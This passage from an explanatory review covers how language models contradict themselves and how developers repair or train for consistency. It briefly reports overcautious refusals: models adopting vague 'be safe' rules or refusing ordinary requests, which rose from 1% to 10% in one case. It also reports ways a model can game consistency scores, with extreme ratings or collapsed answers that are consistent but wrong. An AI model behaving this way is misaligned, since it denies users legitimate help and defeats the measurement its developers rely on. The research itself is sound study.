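Models trained to reason at length usually contradict themselves less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradiction rate in the comparisons fell from 1.84% to 0.04% with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking, and DeepSeek-R1's was less than a third of DeepSeek V3's. Such models also did much better on the invented maps. However, every model in the comparisons, including GPT-4o-mini, wrote out some reasoning, so the results show a benefit from training or extra thinking, not from reasoning itself. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, did as well as DeepSeek-R1.

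Asking ordinary models to think step by step can worsen their judgements. It lowered most of the transitivity scores that Liu and colleagues measured in 2024, and Song, Yu and Yoon found that it tended to strengthen models' bias towards answering "no".

More thinking does not always help either. When the limit on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of contradictory pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. At the smaller limit, at least one of ten replies gave no clear answer on 27.1% of questions, compared with 6.5% at the larger limit. About 80% of the contradictory pairs at the larger limit included a question that the model had sometimes declined to answer at the smaller one. After inspecting the replies, Arcuschin and colleagues concluded that the model had used the longer reasoning to invent grounds for a yes or no. The lower rate at the smaller limit was therefore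 partly due to replies of "I don't know", which do not count as contradictions.

These results fit together if reasoning helps mainly by giving the model better information. In the example of X and Y, raising the probability from 70% to 99% cuts the rate of contradictions from 61% to 4%, even if the leaning stays the same. Reasoning can raise the probability when the model has the relevant facts or can calculate the answer. Wan and colleagues found that reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on algebra problems from 29% to 48%, but on common-sense questions only from 71% to 74%. If the model does not have a film's date, it cannot calculate it, and it can invent different dates in separate conversations.

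Transitivity scores may also be lower with reasoning because it makes a model pay more attention to the items and less to their order. A model could do well on the transitivity test by always picking the first item, so its score could fall even as its judgements improved. Comparing swap scores with and without reasoning would test this conjecture.

In Huang's dilemmas, reasoning weakened some leanings and left others in place. It reduced the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to opposite questions by about 70 points. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the leaning towards the last option but not the leaning towards a particular word. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was 1 point without reasoning, 19 with low effort and 11 with high effort. The effort setting can also be misleading, since Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls at low effort.

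Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small leanings of every kind. It also answered the dilemmas so firmly that they could not show whether reasoning had removed its leanings or just left few questions close enough for a leaning to change the answer.

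## Methods for making answers consistent

A developer can make a model's answers more consistent either by collecting them and changing some until no contradiction remains, or by training the model to produce fewer contradictions. Both methods make contradictions rarer, but whether they also improve accuracy depends on which answers change.

### Repairing a set of answers

A program can repair a set of answers by asking the model all the related questions, looking for answers that cannot all be true, and changing as few answers as possible to remove every conflict.

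Take Boston, Rome, New York and Madrid, in order from north to south. Suppose that a model gets five of the six comparisons right but answers that Madrid is north of Boston. Its answers contain two three-city cycles, where ">" means "north of":

Boston > Rome > Madrid > Boston

Boston > New York > Madrid > Boston

Only the comparison of Madrid with Boston is in both cycles, so reversing it is the only single change that makes the answers consistent, and it also makes that comparison correct.

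Repair works less well when the wrong answer is about two cities closer together in the order.

| The one wrong answer | Three-city cycles | Single changes that make the answers consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid north of Boston | 2 | One, which is correct |
| Madrid north of Rome | 1 | Three, of which one is correct |
| Madrid north of New York | 0 | None needed, so the error stays |

When several repairs are equally small, the program can use the model's confidence to choose between them. In the second row, the cycle is Rome > New York > Madrid > Rome. If the model gives these three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the program should reverse the last. More generally, it can give each answer a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the answer's probability, and make the answers consistent by reversing those with the smallest total weight. If the answers are independent, this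 finds the most probable consistent set. This method helps only if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong.

Finding the smallest repair takes too long for long lists, so Lin and colleagues use two shortcuts. Their graph method ranks places by number of incoming arrows, as in their inconsistency score, and reverses every answer that disagrees with the ranking. This can change more answers than necessary. In the example with Madrid and Boston, Boston and Rome tie with one incoming arrow each, and New York and Madrid tie with two. The program reverses one, two or three answers, depending on how it breaks the ties.

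Their energy method starts from a consistent order and adjusts it to fit the answers. It gives each place *i* a position *x*ᵢ on a line. Every answer that *i* comes before *j* has a cost, or "energy", of

max(0, 1 + *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ),

which is zero when *i* is at least one unit ahead of *j*. The program moves the places step by step to lower the total. With the four cities at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in their true order, the five right answers cost nothing and the wrong one costs 1 + 3 − 0 = 4. Moving Madrid to the front would satisfy the wrong answer but raise the total to 7.

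To test the energy method, Lin and colleagues took the true relations between the US states and reversed some at random. When they reversed only a few, the method recovered almost the true order. The remaining error grew roughly in proportion to the share reversed, up to about 30%.

Real answers can be much worse than that. After repair, Qwen2 7B's answers about the states formed a consistent map, but the states' positions on it looked nearly random. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers about recent figures, the energy method produced an order that conflicted with about 56% of the answers, so the reverse order would have fitted them better.

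### Repair with logical rules

Repairing statements such as "an albatross is a bird" requires rules about which statements imply or exclude others, because such statements do not form a ranking. BeliefBank, a 2021 system that Cheng and colleagues describe, stored a model's answers and reversed those that clashed with the rest. It chose which answers to reverse using a *weighted MaxSAT solver*, a program that looks for the set of true and false labels that satisfies the most important conditions.

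ConCoRD used a second language model to judge which answers supported or contradicted each other, then passed these judgements to a solver. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), which introduced the system, reports that it raised an image question-answering model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points. ConCoRD could also update a model's answers using new information without retraining it.

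Newer systems often have the model resolve a conflict instead of reversing an answer themselves. *LogicVault* describes one that translates each reply into formal logic and checks it against all earlier replies. If they conflict, the system sends the model the smallest set of statements that cannot all be true and asks for a correction. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* tests a similar method on 390 groups of related questions. With this method, the consistency score rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on single questions stayed about the same.

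ConsistencyBench includes a repair method, Consistency-Guided Decoding, which also uses a language model to detect contradictions between answers. According to *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, it raised the share of consistent sets by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models, and accuracy by 2.8 points. The gain in consistency may simply reflect the gain in accuracy. By the same arithmetic as for GPT-4.1, a rise in accuracy from 83% to 85.8% would by itself increase the share of sets with every answer right by 0.858^3.86 − 0.83^3.86, or about 6.7 points.

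### How repair can spread an error

The main objection to all these methods is that they can make a model consistently wrong. Lin and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that puts every country at the North Pole. Its answers would be useless even though they don't contradict each other.

A single misplaced city is enough to show the problem. Add Philadelphia, which lies just south of Madrid, to the four cities. Suppose that the model thinks of Rome as a southern city and answers that Madrid and Philadelphia are both north of it. But it has also learned the surprising fact that Rome is north of New York. Its other answers are right, so it has eight right answers out of ten and two three-city cycles:

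Rome > New York > Madrid > Rome

Rome > New York > Philadelphia > Rome

The only comparison in both cycles is Rome with New York, which the model got right. The smallest repair reverses that answer and puts Rome last. The answers are now consistent, but only seven are right.

The program changed the answer that conflicted with the others, as it had with Madrid and Boston. There the answer was wrong, but here it is right, and the pattern of conflicts is the same in both cases. Repair therefore works when errors are few and scattered, because the right answers outnumber the wrong one in each conflict. It fails when errors share a cause, such as a mistake about where Rome is, because the wrong answers then agree with each other. If the model had also been wrong about Rome and New York, there would have been no contradiction to repair.

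Defenders of these methods can reply that a few reliable answers are often enough to correct the rest. Suppose we confirm in an atlas that Rome is north of New York and New York is north of Madrid. Rome must then be north of Madrid. With those answers fixed, the smallest change that resolves the remaining conflicts also puts Rome north of Philadelphia.

| | Right answers out of ten | Contradictory? |
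|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8 | Yes |
| After the smallest repair | 7 | No |
| After the smallest repair that keeps the two confirmed answers | 10 | No |

Checking two answers, both of which the model already had right, corrected two others. The same idea is behind the most successful training methods.

### Training on a repaired ranking

Liu and colleagues repair the training data instead of the model's answers. Their method, REPAIR, starts from people's pairwise comparisons, which may be incomplete or contradictory. It gives each item a score of

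(wins − losses) ÷ comparisons,

ranks the items by this score, and trains the model on the comparisons that the ranking implies. In the example with Madrid and Boston, Boston and Rome score 1/3 and New York and Madrid score −1/3, which is enough to put Boston back above Madrid.

The researchers used about 14,800 comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of them at random to imitate careless raters. REPAIR turned these into 30,900 comparisons without contradictions. Adding the opposite question for each pair doubled that number. The researchers then trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B on each version of the data.

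| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity, groups of five | Swap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| After REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| After REPAIR, with opposite questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the improvement in transitivity and swap scores. REPAIR added about three points to each score and left agreement with people essentially unchanged. The model learned to handle opposite questions only when the training data included them, so improving one kind of consistency did not improve the other.

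### Training with logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models on known facts together with rules such as "if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross is an animal". For each rule, they add up the probabilities of all the combinations of answers that the rule allows, and train the model to raise the total:

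loss = −log Σ (probability of each combination that obeys the rule).

Suppose a model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross is an animal" a probability of 0.4. The only inconsistent combination is yes to the first and no to the second, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The consistent combinations therefore have a total probability of 0.46. The model could raise this total by becoming more confident that albatrosses are animals or less confident that they are birds. If the training data also include the fact that an albatross is a bird, only yes to both counts as correct, and the model has to raise both probabilities.

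The researchers trained Macaw, the older question-answering model, on facts about seven kinds of thing and tested it on facts about 85. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model picks out the true statements. The last column shows the share of rules the model obeyed, counting only rules whose first statement it accepted.

| Training | F1 on all facts | Rules obeyed |
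|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, but with ConCoRD's repair | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A limited set of facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| The same facts, with rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Those facts plus others, 10% of the full set | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The same 10%, with rules | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Those facts plus others, 75% of the full set | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same 75%, with rules | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The rules helped most when there were few facts to train on, greatly raising accuracy and consistency. Training on those few facts alone failed because about 90% of them were false statements, so the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. With more facts, training on them alone was slightly more accurate than using the rules and almost as consistent.

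A model can follow one kind of logical rule and break another. After training only on implications, Llama 2 7B had an F1 score of 0.98 and followed 99% of the implications, but it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time, down from 34% before training. Training on implications and negations together raised that rate to 82%, but the F1 score fell to 0.75 and the share of implications followed fell to 76%.

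The rules also have to be true. A model that learns that every bird can fly will consistently conclude that penguins can fly, which is wrong. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can damage both consistency and fluency, and that someone could deliberately use the method to push a model towards false conclusions.

### Matching behaviour to stated principles

A model can also contradict its own description of what it does, for example by saying that it refuses requests for discriminatory text and then writing some. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid this with reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a higher reward more likely. They ask the model in one prompt how it handles a type of request, and give it a request of that type in another. The reward depends on how well the description fits the response. Training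 can change either the description or the behaviour to make the two match.

In the first experiment, a model learned to simulate flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. It then had to state each coin's chance. For ten coins left out of the consistency training, the stated chances accounted for 24% of the variation in the model's own flips before the training and 64% after it. Training on the correct chances for the other coins did no better, at 62%.

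The second experiment tested refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. Another model read Llama's stated rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were accurate. Llama refused 36% of such requests before training and 92% after training that changed only its stated rules. Training that instead changed its behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests on a safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%, but also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original 62% in every version.

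A model can most easily be consistent in this sense by stating a rule so vague that any behaviour fits it. Pres and colleagues found that models often settled on "be safe" as a rule for everything. A model that says it refuses every request, and does, is also perfectly consistent. To prevent both problems, the researchers asked for descriptions with specific conditions and penalised needless refusals. They also had several model judges with different ethical outlooks score how well the descriptions matched the behaviour, since a vague rule should lead them to different verdicts.

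### Penalties for guaranteed losses

The largest guaranteed profit that a bettor could make from a model's probabilities measures how inconsistent they are. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes also using this profit as a training penalty, by adding it to the quantity that training minimises. Computing it requires only the model's probabilities and the logical relations between the questions, so a developer can generate unlimited training questions without knowing any answers. The paper proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices between goods and between investments, but does not test any of the penalties in training. Andrews stresses that coherence does not restrict which beliefs or goals a model has, so other training signals are still essential.

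Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that ordinary training alone will not make a model's answers consistent, however much text it uses. Suppose half of all authors assert a statement and half deny it, with the first group writing 80% of formal text and the second writing 80% of casual text. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the statement a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. Both probabilities correctly predict the text, but a bettor can profit from the difference whether or not the statement is true.

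To test the penalty, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts with known answers and penalised two kinds of profit:

- from a statement and its negation, |P(statement) + P(negation) − 1| / 2
- from the same statement in a Russian and an English question, |P(Russian) − P(English)| / 2

In the first experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated the profit from negations, but in two of the four runs the model became consistent but less accurate. A model could do this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

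The second experiment added an *anchor*, a penalty of (*p* − *t*)² on each statement whose truth was known. Here *p* is the model's probability that the statement is true, and *t* is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit between languages (mean) | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on transitive inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, facts only | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
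| First experiment, with profit penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Second experiment, with profit penalty and anchor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

With the anchor, consistency improved greatly and accuracy changed little. The anchor alone cut the profit on negations to 0.118, which accounts for part of the improvement there, but it did not reduce the profit between languages. Training also made the model's probabilities more coherent on transitive chains, which the penalty did not cover. The method is not yet dependable on a larger scale. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed on factual questions, although weakening the penalty or strengthening the anchor prevented this in four later runs.

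Dragonevskiy also tried to make the original model's answers consistent without training it, by replacing its probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on statements paired with rewordings.

The fall is consistent with the proof that coherent probabilities can always be closer to the truth, because "closer" there refers to squared error. Suppose a statement is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.15 in another. Averaging makes both 0.35. The total squared error falls from 0.925 to 0.845, but both probabilities are now below 0.5, so both answers are wrong instead of one.

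### Consistency where nobody knows the answers

Developers can check a model's answers about geography against a map, but they have no agreed answers to philosophical questions such as whether insects are conscious. Caspar Oesterheld has investigated whether they could use consistency instead. People who disagree about a philosophical question can still agree that two wordings of it need the same answer, and that if a theory implies a conclusion, a model should be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the theory. Developers could generate and check many such questions automatically.

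This is only useful if consistent models also reason better. In a preliminary experiment, Oesterheld had models rate critiques from a dataset that tests this kind of reasoning, then rate 398 reworded versions. His measure of inconsistency is

(average rating of the original − average rating of the rewording)² ÷ variance of the model's ratings across the dataset,

averaged over the pairs and corrected for sampling noise. The division prevents a model from scoring well by giving everything nearly the same rating. He compared this measure with each model's error rate in ranking the critiques.

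| What varied | Number compared | Correlation between inconsistency and error |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with one extreme case left out | 32 | 0.38 |
| The prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 |
| The prompt and temperature for Claude 3 Haiku | 105 | 0.03 |

The first correlation falls to 0.19 when the extreme case is included. It could also arise simply because more capable models do better at everything. The comparison of prompts avoids that problem by keeping the model the same, and Oesterheld considers it more important because developers can easily change a prompt. But a correlation of 0.24 means inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the variation in error (0.24² = 0.058), and for Claude 3 Haiku there was almost no relation.

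A weak correlation could still be useful for choosing between prompts. Training is riskier because it rewards any way of becoming consistent, including ones unrelated to good reasoning. Oesterheld notes that a model could improve its score by giving more ratings of exactly 0 or 1, which would raise the variance in the score's denominator. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs are an extreme example of this problem. The remedy there was a set of known answers, which philosophy mostly lacks.

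### Repairing moral judgements

A contradiction in moral judgements may come from a disagreement worth keeping. If the majority judgements of three moral outlooks form a cycle, as those of the three guidebooks did, reversing any one judgement removes the cycle. But the resulting ranking matches one outlook's exactly and discards the other two, even though the program would report only that it had corrected a single answer.

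REPAIR carries a similar risk if the comparisons come from people with different values, because it treats their disagreement as noise around one true ranking. Chawla and colleagues found three orderings in people's Moral Machine choices. A model trained to follow the most common one would be more consistent but would lose the other two.

One way to avoid this is to require consistency only within a point of view. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within that role, since different roles need not have the same probabilities. A model could then reason consistently from each of several moral outlooks and tell the user where the outlooks differ.

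A program can correct failures of the swap test by asking the question in both orders and averaging the probabilities. This does not require choosing a moral outlook, because no outlook makes the verdict depend on which act comes first in the question. For a model as sensitive to order as Grok, however, the average may be close to 50–50 for many pairs.
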